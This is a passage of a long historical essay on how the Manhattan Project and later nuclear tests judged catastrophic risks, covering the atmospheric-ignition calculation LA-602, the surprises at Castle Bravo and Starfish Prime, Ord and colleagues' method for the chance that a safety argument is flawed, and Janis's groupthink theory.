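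Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) dates the trip to July 1943, but Bethe placed it in 1942, as do the nuclear physicists Wiescher and Langanke in their history, *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024).

Accounts also differ on what the two men decided. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, which suggests he would have stopped the project unless the bomb proved safe. Wiescher and Langanke report that, in Compton's memoir, he and Oppenheimer agreed that they needed further experiments. According to Nautilus, they decided to continue for fear of a German bomb while they tried to measure the risk. The calculations were soon reassuring, so nobody had to choose between these positions.

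Bethe did the first of these calculations while Oppenheimer was away. All nuclei carry a positive charge and so repel one another. A nitrogen nucleus has seven times the charge of a deuterium nucleus, so at a given distance two nitrogen nuclei repel each other 49 times as strongly as two deuterium nuclei. Bethe found it "incredibly unlikely" that nitrogen nuclei would get close enough to react. He recalled that Teller was quickly convinced, as was Oppenheimer when he returned.

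A present-day Los Alamos scientist told Spivey (2023, *The Los Alamos Primer*) a version of the story in which Bethe went away for an hour and came back saying "rubbish". The hour may be legend, but Bethe could probably have made a rough estimate that quickly, because he was an authority on fusion who had worked out the main reactions that power the Sun.

Ord points out that if Teller had been right, a German test could have destroyed the world just as easily as an American one. The Americans could not have made themselves safe just by cancelling their own bomb. They would also have had to convince the Germans that the danger was real, which would have meant revealing their secret work on a bomb.

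### The state of the argument at Trinity

Bethe recalled that Teller later assigned the problem to the physicist Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos, and that Konopinski and a colleague wrote "one or two very good papers" on it. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943, which remains unpublished. The detailed argument that is publicly available is in LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin. It is dated 14 August 1946, almost thirteen months after the Trinity test, so it does not prove how complete the argument was when the project's leaders went ahead.

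According to Wiescher and Langanke, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the Trinity test, so ignition could not then be "deemed impossible". Teller conceded in a letter to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because at Trinity they had relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts". However, he was then promoting the hydrogen bomb and had an interest in making it look safe by comparison.

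The mood at the test site is harder to interpret. Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire, which Bethe remembered as a joke to relieve the tension. The length of the flash stunned James Conant, a chemist who helped run the project, and he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire. Bethe told Horgan that the idea never crossed his mind that morning. He was worried that the initiator, a part he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle. *The Berkeley summer study*, a short history by Seidel, a historian of the laboratory, describes Teller's worry as "not entirely extinguished until the Trinity test", even though Bethe had shown theoretically that ignition could not happen.

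Compton was one of those who remained uneasy. According to Bethe, he had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's much better ones. Yet Compton was the leading expert on how light scatters off electrons, a process that turned out to help protect the atmosphere. He ran the project's Chicago laboratory and already knew about the bomb, so showing him the work would not have compromised secrecy. If Bethe remembered correctly, the project missed a chance for expert review that its own rules allowed.

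Haste is a less convincing explanation for gaps in the check. The three years between Teller's question and the first test were ample time for calculation. Measuring how nitrogen fuses would have been much harder, because the experiment eventually required a specially built accelerator.

### How LA-602 rules out a fire

A fusion reaction in air can sustain itself only if it releases energy faster than the air loses it. LA-602 therefore compares the two rates at different temperatures and calls the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". As long as this factor is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out.

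The report's stated policy was to exaggerate the danger wherever the facts were uncertain. To estimate the gains, the three physicists needed the cross-section for fusion, which is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. They assumed that nuclei would fuse whenever they touched, which gave a cross-section of 2 barns. (A barn is a trillionth of a trillionth of a square centimetre.) They did the calculation twice, once with 2 barns at every energy and once with a smaller figure for slower nuclei, which usually repel each other before they touch.

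They also assumed that every fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei turn into magnesium and a fast helium nucleus. Most of the alternative reactions release less. One releases more, but it is rare, and much of its energy would escape as a gamma ray. Finally, they assumed that the energy from each fusion would stay where it was released and go first to heating other nuclei, which would make ignition most likely.

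The energy losses happen through electrons, which break free of their atoms at these temperatures and gain energy in collisions with fast nuclei. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off X-rays, which escape through the surrounding air and carry the energy away.

On these assumptions, losses exceed gains at every temperature. The safety factor is very large at low temperatures, because few nuclei move fast enough to fuse. It falls as the air gets hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at a temperature just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

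The factor of 1.6 understates the margin of safety because it already includes the exaggerations. The gains are proportional to both the cross-section and the energy per fusion, while the losses at a given temperature depend on neither. Halving the cross-section from 2 barns to 1 would therefore double the minimum factor to about 3.2. For the gains to match the losses, the true cross-section would have to be more than 3.2 barns, well above the figure that already assumed every contact led to fusion.

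A bomb would also have to heat enough air. The fast helium nuclei travel about 57 metres before they stop, so in a smaller hot region many of them would carry their energy out into cold air. LA-602 therefore considers a sphere of air with a radius of 57 metres. Heating it to 10 MeV would take the energy from about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if every atom split and all the energy went into the air. LA-602 estimates that at most 1% of the energy would go into the air, so the bomb would need about 150,000 tonnes. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, most of which did not split.

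The report considered possible ways around this limit. A hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous for its size, because less of its energy would turn into radiation inside the bomb. Some reactions would produce only heavier fragments, which stop within about 7 metres, so a much smaller region would be enough for ignition. But those reactions release less energy, which makes the safety factor larger. The report also considered hydrogen in steam thrown up by an explosion over the sea, but found it would add little.

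With a much bigger bomb, a further effect called Compton scattering would help cool the fire. X-rays escape from a small hot region without hitting anything, but in a large one they collide with hot electrons on the way out and usually take energy from them, so the electrons cool faster. The fire loses more energy this way as it grows, and LA-602 concludes that this would stop it within a distance that is short compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

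One apparent objection is that radiation cannot always escape. Wiescher and Langanke note that the Trinity fireball was opaque at first and trapped its heat. But LA-602 points out that trapped radiation has to be heated as well, and that filling the space with radiation at the necessary temperature would take vastly more energy than the fusing nitrogen could supply.

### What the report left open

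LA-602's abstract calls a chain reaction in air impossible, but the paper's conclusion is more cautious. It calls it "unreasonable to expect" that the nitrogen reaction could spread, and considers unlimited spread even less likely. It mentions a "distant possibility" that the atmosphere might burn in some other, less simple way, and warns that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. LA-602 calls further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

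According to the report's abstract, Compton scattering would prevent a chain reaction even with much larger bombs, as the longer quotation in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* shows. Wiescher and Langanke read the abstract as leaving that danger open, but the report's remaining doubts are in its conclusion and concern processes outside its analysis.

A letter from an outsider may have prompted LA-602. In March 1946, before a planned underwater test, the Nobel prizewinner Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that an atomic bomb might set off fusion in water. Bridgman was an expert on high pressures and admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. His main fear was that the public would turn against science if it later learned that physicists had justified the test with a weak argument. His letter reached General Groves, and LA-602 followed five months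 later.

The further work came in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how nitrogen, oxygen and similar nuclei fuse. The question had become more pressing by then because the planned hydrogen bombs were up to a thousand times as powerful as the Trinity device. Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists who made the measurements, said that for security reasons nobody told the experimenters directly what the measurements were for. The results were still useful, but experimenters who did not know the purpose of the work could not easily suggest what else to measure.

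The results supported LA-602's conclusion. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nitrogen fused less readily than LA-602 had assumed. Nuclear explosions also heat the air to only a few million degrees, at most one ten-thousandth of the temperature at which the safety factor was lowest. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton test in 1961, the largest nuclear explosion ever, did not ignite the atmosphere.

Wiescher and Langanke also identify a reaction that LA-602 did not consider, although the report analysed what bombs might do to nitrogen. Neutrons from the explosions turned some of the nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon, and by the 1960s the tests had doubled its concentration in the Earth's atmosphere. This reaction could not have started a fire, so its omission does not undermine the main result.

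### Three in a million

The often-repeated figure of a three-in-a-million chance that the test would destroy the world comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on a conversation with Compton. As Inside Science quotes it, Compton said he would not have gone ahead if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Buck then wrote that calculation had proved the figure "slightly less". Three in a million was therefore supposedly the most that Compton would accept, although many retellings present it as the chance that the scientists calculated.

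There are good reasons to doubt even that. LA-602 calculates a ratio of losses to gains, not a probability. To get a probability from that ratio, someone would have had to estimate the chance that the argument was wrong, and there is no sign that anyone did. Nautilus questions how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, because many of Compton's remarks in it closely match his 1956 memoir. Bethe thought that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton.

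The number also changed as people repeated it. An addendum to Horgan's interview gives it as one in three million, which is a ninth of the earlier figure of three in a million.

If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, it was less strict than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

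Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics in Illinois, revived the figure in 1975. In a letter to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* called "The Ultimate Catastrophe", he warned that a nuclear explosion might burn all the nitrogen in the air and all the hydrogen in the oceans. Bethe replied that there had never been such a probability and that ignition was "simply impossible". The director of Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, the second American weapons laboratory, reached the same conclusion in a classified letter to the government. Dudley accepted some of the criticisms but suggested other ways in which a runaway reaction might start. The *Bulletin*'s editor then closed the exchange in Bethe's favour.

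Secrecy probably helped the story survive. *Manhattan District History*, the official history of Los Alamos, stated that "science and common sense" had ruled out ignition, but it was written in 1946 and 1947 and not distributed until December 1961 (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961). LA-602 became public in 1973 according to Nautilus, or in 1979 according to Wiescher and Langanke. If the later date is right, Dudley could not have read the calculation that answered his claim.

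Dudley was wrong about the physics, but his request for new calculations on a modern computer seems to have been useful. In 1979 two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published an analysis that ruled out a spreading nuclear explosion in the Earth's air or oceans under any circumstances. They calculated that such an explosion in the oceans would require about twenty times as much deuterium as the oceans contain, and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons, or 400,000 times that of the largest ever exploded.

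### Was the matter settled before the test?

Bethe and other physicists who consider the matter closed rely on a bounding argument. They needed only an upper limit on how readily nitrogen fuses, rather than the exact value, and to show that even at that limit the air would lose energy faster than it gained it. Defenders of the wartime scientists were still making this case in 2026. They reject the popular story that the project tested a bomb without knowing whether everyone would die.

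This defence is strong for the reaction Teller feared. The physicists would have been wrong about it only if they had underestimated the cross-section and also misjudged, by a factor of many thousands, how much air a bomb could heat. Their experience with deuterium also supports the defence. In 1942 they expected an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium easily, but they later found this very difficult, even though deuterium fuses far more readily than nitrogen. But a bounding argument covers only the processes that physicists have thought of. Bethe's statement that ignition was never a matter of probabilities is true of the atmosphere, which either can burn or cannot, but the people deciding whether to test in July 1945 still had to consider the chance that they had made a mistake.

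Ord credits the team with taking the danger seriously but worries that its calculation could have been wrong. He points out that the work received less external review than an ordinary academic paper because it was secret. He thinks the chance of a major error in such a calculation should be below 1%, and the later mistake over Castle Bravo makes him doubt that the team met this standard.

Motivated thinking, which Ord also feared, seems a smaller problem here than secrecy. Teller was the keenest advocate of the hydrogen bomb, yet he raised the danger himself. In a 1982 interview quoted by Nautilus, Bethe said he had disbelieved it "from the first minute". His disbelief might have made him less thorough, but Konopinski later went over the problem in much more detail. The lack of independent review is harder to excuse. Konopinski worked at the laboratory that was building the bomb, and his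 co-authors included Teller, whose idea they were checking.

Ord objects that the decision was not the scientists' alone to make. A physicist could reply that they needed no permission because there was no risk. This reply works only if the scientists had ruled out the risk beforehand, and outsiders had no way to tell whether they had. Consulting other countries during the war would have revealed the bomb, but telling the president would not. Ellsberg, the former RAND analyst, later wrote that there is no evidence that the scientists raised the question with any civilian officials.

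In Germany a similar question did reach the head of government, but it concerned fission, not the fusion that worried Teller. Speer recalled that Heisenberg had given him no final answer on whether a fission chain reaction might continue out of control. Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought that the Earth under his rule might turn into a glowing star, though he sometimes joked about it. Nautilus and Inside Science both attribute Germany's decision not to pursue a bomb to practical obstacles rather than this fear. Speer's account is therefore evidence that a secret programme could put such a question to its political leader, but not that doing so made the programme safer. Hitler was given no calculation and had no independent scientists to help him judge the risk.

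## How far should a secret risk calculation be trusted?

The Manhattan Project's physicists relied on an argument to rule out igniting the atmosphere, and even good arguments sometimes contain unnoticed mistakes. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead therefore needed to consider both the risk the physicists had calculated and the chance that their calculation was wrong. When the calculated risk is very small, the chance of a mistake can easily matter more.

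### Adding the chance of a mistake

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to combine the two. Let X be the disaster and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

A safety report provides only P(X|A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. It omits P(not A), the chance that the argument is flawed, and P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. This last figure can be small, because a flawed argument may still reach the right conclusion.

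Suppose, for illustration, that a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in ten thousand chance of disaster if it is. The possibility that the argument is sound then contributes almost exactly one in a billion to the total risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million, which is about a hundred times as much.

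In this example, if the scientists refined their calculation and brought the figure down from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total risk would fall by only about 1%. Halving the chance of a flaw would cut the total risk by nearly half.

The same is true when experts say that a disaster is impossible, as Bethe did about igniting the atmosphere. They are saying that P(X|A) is zero, but the second term, the risk from a flawed argument, remains. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme case. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. But if there were even a one in a billion chance that his argument was flawed, and a one in a billion chance of disaster if it was, the risk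 would be 10⁻¹⁸, far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

To gauge how often scientific arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers escape retraction, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying. These figures are only a rough guide to errors in risk calculations, because physicists checking whether their work could destroy the world presumably take more care.

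An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed in its theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. A model fails when scientists understand the theory but leave out something that matters in the case at hand. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. If, for illustration, the theory is 99.9% likely to be adequate, and the model and calculation 99% each, the argument has about a 2% chance of being flawed. Checking the arithmetic repeatedly would remove less than half of that chance.

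### The number nobody can measure

The least certain part of the formula is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. That chance is a guess, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. In the example above, lowering the chance from one in ten thousand to one in ten million would reduce the flaw's contribution to a tenth of the report's figure. Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand in their example, and find that the flaw raises the risk a thousandfold.

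A decision to go ahead with a project depends on a guess about risk, usually an unstated one, so an estimate that favours stopping shouldn't be dismissed just because it is also a guess. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about risk management in general. When a choice is unavoidable, people have to work with rough probabilities drawn from expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice.

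The formula is useful even when the last number is unknown, because it can show how low that number would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Suppose that officials in 1945 would have accepted a risk of 1,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. With 2.3 billion people alive, the chance of ignition would have had to be below one in 2.3 million. If there was a 1% chance that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of ignition given a flaw would have had to be below about one in 23,000.

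The physicists could have defended a figure that low, because a disaster required LA-602 to be wrong both about heat loss and about how much air a bomb could heat. If each part of the argument had a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors were unrelated, the chance of both being wrong would be 1 in 10,000. However, the same three physicists wrote both parts, and people who overlook something in one calculation may well overlook it in the next.

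Another objection is that the formula would forbid almost everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* calls this kind of objection "Pascal's mugging", the fear that people could block any activity by claiming it has a tiny chance of enormous harm. Ord and colleagues reply that a pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than not dropping it. An atomic explosion in air was different, because physicists could describe how it might start a fire.

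They also accept that their argument could be mistaken. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, and that a report's figure of one in a billion should be believed. If the right figure is otherwise one in a million, the average weighted by those chances is still about one in ten million.

### Castle Bravo

Ord and colleagues use Castle Bravo, the test that made Ord doubt the ignition calculation, as their example of a model that failed. The bomb exploded on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands with a yield of 15 megatons. The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People* puts the forecast at about 5 megatons, while Ord and colleagues give a range of 4 to 8. The yield was nearly double even the highest of these figures.

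Fallout landed on inhabited atolls to the east. American forces did not evacuate Rongelap and Utirik for two to three days, by which time many people from Rongelap had radiation sickness and burns. Fallout also landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* calls it the largest nuclear contamination accident in American history. The wrong forecast was only part of the cause. The larger explosion produced more fallout and spread it further, but the wind determined where it went.

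Ord gives the usual explanation, that the designers wrongly treated lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, as inert. Neutrons can turn lithium into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Slow neutrons readily do this to lithium-6, but the more common lithium-7 needs fast ones.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say this explanation is false. They and their colleagues at Los Alamos ran the problem on the laboratory's modern computer codes and found that lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to the yield. A scientist at Livermore got similar results with different codes.

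People understandably believed the lithium story. Before the test, scientists had hardly studied how lithium-7 produces tritium. A paper published on the day of the explosion estimated one part of the reaction at about a seventh of the modern value for the whole. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate close to today's, mostly from measurements that already existed. The laboratory had evidently not known something it could have known, and this looked like the cause of the surprise.

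Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault, perhaps in how the calculation modelled materials under extreme heat and pressure. They doubt anyone will ever fully understand the discrepancy, because weapons development was moving so fast that few documents explain how the scientists resolved it.

If the new account is right, Bravo is still an example of a serious error by capable scientists, but the error itself is unknown. In that case, experts also seem to have repeated a wrong diagnosis for decades, in books and in the laboratory's internal documents. Outsiders could not easily have corrected it without the bomb's design. They cannot easily check the new account either, because the article gives the results of the calculations but not the calculations themselves.

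Ignorance was probably the main reason for the bad forecast. The first American hydrogen device had used liquid fuel, whereas Bravo used solid lithium fuel. Haste may have contributed, and it certainly led to poor records. The evidence that secrecy contributed is weaker, because there is no sign that an outside reviewer in 1954 would have known better. Secrecy did make it harder to learn from the mistake.

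### Starfish Prime

The Earth's magnetic field traps charged particles in zones called the Van Allen belts, which the physicist James Van Allen discovered in 1958. On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb, Starfish Prime, 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific. The explosion filled part of this region with electrons, creating a new belt.

Hoerlin, who had worked on these tests at Los Alamos, reviewed them for the laboratory in *United States High-Altitude Test Experiences* (1976). He acknowledged that nobody had expected the belt to be so intense, to last so long or to damage three satellites already in orbit. Ariel, a joint American and British satellite, began to fail after four days as radiation damaged its solar cells. Two American satellites, Transit 4B and Traac, stopped transmitting within six weeks. According to Van Allen's measurements, about a tenth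 of the electrons remained after a year. National Geographic's *Why the US once set off a nuclear bomb in space* reports that the belt lasted at least ten years and also destroyed Telstar, a communications satellite launched the day after the test. Telstar kept transmitting until February 1963, however.

Forecasts had been much milder. According to the magazine Time, American scientists including Van Allen predicted that any extra radiation would disperse in a few days. The New Zealand Press Association's *Two Weeks Before Bomb Effect Known* reported that, the day after the explosion, scientists still doubted it had measurably affected the natural belt.

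In May, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, had also released an expert panel's forecast, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1962). The panel expected relatively few trapped electrons, in a thin shell, and thought that most would disappear within hours or days. But this part of the forecast seems to concern a test of a smaller bomb at a greater height, which the government later cancelled. It shows what officials thought about such explosions, but it is not a direct prediction for Starfish.

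Secrecy explains little here. The government announced the yield, height and time of the test beforehand. British astronomers objected in public, and President Kennedy asked for the panel's review in response. The test received much more scrutiny than Trinity had, though the panel reported to the government that wanted to go ahead.

The panel had very little evidence to go on. Scientists had known about the natural belts for only four years, and the best precedent was Argus, a set of three American explosions over the South Atlantic in 1958. These also created artificial belts, which lasted several weeks. But the Argus bombs had yields of only 1 to 2 kilotons, so Starfish was at least 700 times as powerful. The Department of Defense had carried out the first Argus explosion four months after deciding to proceed, and Hoerlin agreed with a critic that the department had measured the results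 poorly. This haste probably weakened the evidence available to the panel in 1962.

An earlier high-altitude test, Teak, had posed a similar problem. In a classified 1957 document, Bethe wrote that he could hope to predict only the scale of its effects, not the details. He regretted that the government could not plan the test "with greater leisure" and with more instruments.

The critics were not reliable forecasters either. Before the test, the British astronomer Martin Ryle thought the effects were likely to be irreversible, according to another report in Time. Two months after it, scientists at Bell, the company behind Telstar, claimed that the belt had captured more than half of the electrons that could have entered it, but the true figure was about 5%. If officials had believed their most worried critics, they would have overestimated the danger, though they would have protected the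 satellites.

### Fire and smoke

The Bravo and Starfish tests surprised their planners immediately, but other effects of nuclear weapons went unnoticed or uncounted for decades. These effects concern the deliberate use of weapons rather than the risks of developing them, but they are a useful test of whether a secretive organisation notices what its technology can do.

In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden, a scholar of military organisations, examines why American war planners calculated blast damage from nuclear weapons but left out fire damage. Large nuclear weapons can set cities alight well beyond the area their blast destroys, and fire had burned much of Hiroshima. Eden attributes the omission mainly to habit. During the Second World War, the Air Force had built its expertise around destroying particular targets with explosives. It then paid for research on blast, which made blast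 easier to predict, and planners could then say that fire was too unpredictable to include.

The planners' caution explains the omission of fire damage better than secrecy or haste does. A planner who must be sure of destroying a target can reasonably count only the damage that is certain. Someone estimating how many people would die needs to count the likely damage too, so the same cautious assumption is reckless for that purpose. Secrecy cannot have hidden the basic facts, because the government sold the public a handbook, *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, which gave the amount of heat needed to ignite various materials. Haste doesn't explain the omission either, since it lasted for decades.

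Nuclear weapons had existed for 37 years, and governments had built tens of thousands of them, when the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested in 1982 that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could block out much of the sunlight. The following year, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that this might cause a severe cooling, which became known as nuclear winter. Scientists still disagree about how severe it would be.

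This delay seems to have happened mainly because nobody connected two facts that everyone knew: cities burn, and smoke blocks light. Scientists needed computer models of the atmosphere to estimate the cooling, but they could have asked a rough version of the question without secret information. University scientists missed it for as long as the weapons laboratories did. War plans left out fire, which may have contributed, because an organisation that does not calculate fires has no reason to ask about their smoke. Scientists working in the open eventually raised the danger, and others could then challenge their figures in public.

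### Are these fair comparisons?

A defender of the wartime physicists could say that Bravo has little bearing on the ignition calculation. Bravo's yield forecast was a best estimate, which should turn out too low about half the time, while the ignition check was a bound based on deliberately worst-case assumptions. Being wrong about a best estimate by a factor of two or three is much less surprising than being wrong about a bound.

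This is largely right, so nobody should apply the error rate for yield forecasts to the ignition check. It is a weaker excuse for Bravo, because the yield was far outside the range that Ord and colleagues report. Bounds can also fail, for example when they leave out a process or when scientists misunderstand what their evidence proves.

Open science provides a good example. Before physicists started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in New York State, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", which could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause equally violent collisions throughout the universe without destroying the Moon or the stars. An influential paper used this kind of argument to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

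In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. People can exist only on a planet that has survived, so they would observe a long history of survival even if planets were destroyed often. The Earth's survival was therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. They corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

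The flaw supports Ord and colleagues' view that experts can miss a serious gap in a safety argument about the whole Earth. It also supports their critics in two ways. First, the argument was public, so openness did not prevent the error, although it did allow outsiders to find it. Second, the conclusion held despite the flaw, with a lower estimate of the risk than before, so a flawed safety argument does not necessarily mean that the experiment is unsafe.

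### What a fair error rate would require

People remember Bravo and Starfish because they went wrong, but Hoerlin also records several correct forecasts, which attract much less attention. In 1957 scientists at Livermore could not agree on a model to predict how much heat the Teak explosion would deliver to the ground below. The eventual forecast for Johnston Island was at most 1 calorie per square centimetre, and the actual dose was about that. The forecast for Orange, the next explosion, was two to three times as much, and the actual dose was about 3 calories.

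Even so, it is hard to say whether the Teak forecast was a success. The forecast figure was correct, but the scientists wrongly concluded that the heat would do no damage. Afterwards they found seabirds hopping around the docks, either blinded or unable to dive because the heat had stripped the protective oils from their feathers.

The record may look no better when every forecast in a small set is counted. Bravo was one of six explosions in the Castle series. According to the enthusiasts' website Sonicbomb, two of the bombs had more than twice their predicted yield and another fizzled. If that is correct, half of the forecasts were badly wrong. But six tests of new designs are a tiny sample, and again these were best estimates.

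A fair error rate would have to start from a list of all the safety calculations a programme made, including the dull ones. Researchers would need the forecasts as written at the time, because memories change. Before the Starfish test, Time reported that Van Allen was "not worried a bit". Within two months of the test, a Time article quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Brief Danger* described him as having predicted a belt of dangerous radiation. Researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as a serious error, and keep bounds separate from best estimates.

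A programme would need a long list of correct safety calculations to show that its serious errors are rare. If each calculation had a 1% chance of serious error, a run of 100 would still be free of them more than a third of the time. It takes about 300 correct calculations in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be similarly confident that it is below one in a thousand.

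Finding out whether secrecy makes serious errors more common would be harder still. Suppose that they occur in 5% of open calculations and 10% of secret ones. Researchers would need more than 400 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and the open and secret calculations would have to be about equally difficult. No state programme has made hundreds of calculations about destroying the world, so researchers would have to study calculations with lower stakes and assume that people make mistakes at a similar rate when the stakes are higher.

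Nobody has compiled such a list for the nuclear programmes, partly because of secrecy. When Hoerlin wrote in 1976, the government still kept the exact heat measurements from its atmospheric tests classified. Ord's suspicion that the wartime team had more than a 1% chance of a major error is therefore a reasonable judgement, but the historical record is not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

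## Was it groupthink?

A mistake can survive in a secret programme because outsiders cannot see it, or because insiders would rather agree with each other than look for it. People often call the second problem groupthink, and the atomic bomb project looks like a good candidate. Its scientists were a close-knit, isolated group who kept working after their original reason, the fear of a German bomb, had gone. But Irving Janis, who made the word famous, meant a specific theory by it, and parts of that theory have done badly in tests.

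### Janis's theory

In *Groupthink*, Janis tried to explain why very able people sometimes make terrible decisions together. One of his main examples was the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that President Kennedy and his advisers approved in 1961. He blamed the group's desire for agreement rather than any lack of ability.

According to a review of the research by Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Janis eventually listed seven conditions that make groupthink more likely:

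- The group is cohesive, which Janis considered the most important condition.
- It is insulated from outsiders.
- Its leader is not impartial.
- It has no methodical procedure for making decisions.
- Its members share an ideology.
- It is under high stress from an outside threat.
- Its members' self-esteem is low, for example after a recent failure.

Janis then described eight symptoms:

1. Members feel invulnerable and take extraordinary risks.
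2. They explain away warnings.
3. They take their own morality for granted.
4. They think of enemy leaders as too evil to negotiate with, or too weak or stupid to be a threat.
5. They put pressure on anyone who expresses doubt.
6. They keep their own doubts to themselves.
7. They believe that everyone agrees, partly because they mistake silence for consent.
8. Some act as "mindguards", who protect the leader and the group from unwelcome information.

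A group with most of these symptoms should make decisions badly in predictable ways. It considers only a few options and does not reconsider its first choice when it learns of new risks. It makes little effort to make rejected options workable. It neglects experts within its own organisation, notices mainly the facts that support its plan, and has no plan for setbacks. Janis later listed seven defects, including a failure to think through the group's objectives.

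Janis distinguished groupthink from staying silent for fear of punishment. In groupthink, people suppress their doubts without meaning to, because they have absorbed the group's norms. The distinction matters for the bomb project, where security officers had the power to punish people.

### How the theory has fared

Esser considers a 1992 study by Philip Tetlock and four colleagues the most rigorous test of groupthink on historical cases. They used published accounts of ten government decisions to compare each group's behaviour with ideal patterns of groupthink and of careful decision-making. Their results matched Janis's verdict on all seven cases he had analysed. Faults in a group's structure and procedures were strongly linked to excessive agreement, which was linked in turn to the symptoms of groupthink and to defective decisions. But cohesion, which Janis thought the most important condition,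 was only weakly linked to excessive agreement, as were stressful circumstances.

Laboratory experiments support the same conclusion. In the eleven that Esser reviewed, researchers gave small groups a problem to solve and varied the conditions, for example by forming groups of friends or of strangers. Cohesive groups did not reliably behave as Janis predicted, and in three experiments their members censored themselves less. A separate analysis of nine experiments found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. Leadership mattered more than cohesion, and groups with directive leaders generally mentioned fewer facts and considered fewer solutions, as the theory predicts.

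These experiments may be an unfair test of Janis's theory. People who meet for a short exercise are very different from colleagues who have lived together behind a fence for two years, and each experiment tested only some of the theory's conditions, so the theory as a whole is closer to untested than refuted. Still, the isolation of Los Alamos and its leader's behaviour are more relevant than the close friendships there, which are not good evidence of groupthink by themselves.

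A bad outcome is not good evidence of groupthink either. Janis developed the theory mainly from fiascos, which encourages people to work backwards from a disaster to a diagnosis. Tetlock and his colleagues found that the disastrous American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980 did not fit the groupthink pattern. Even their study relied on authors who knew how each decision had turned out. Janis also co-wrote a study of 19 international crises, in which American decisions with more procedural defects had worse results. This supports the theory's last step, that bad procedure leads to bad outcomes, but it does not show that a desire for agreement caused the bad procedure.

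People still disagree about whether finishing the atomic bomb was a mistake, so a diagnosis of groupthink has to rest on how the people involved reached their conclusions.

### The scientist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos in January 1944. He wanted a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that in March General Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also told Rotblat that he feared an arms race after the war. Rotblat saw how much labour and money the Americans needed, and he doubted that Germany could manage the same.

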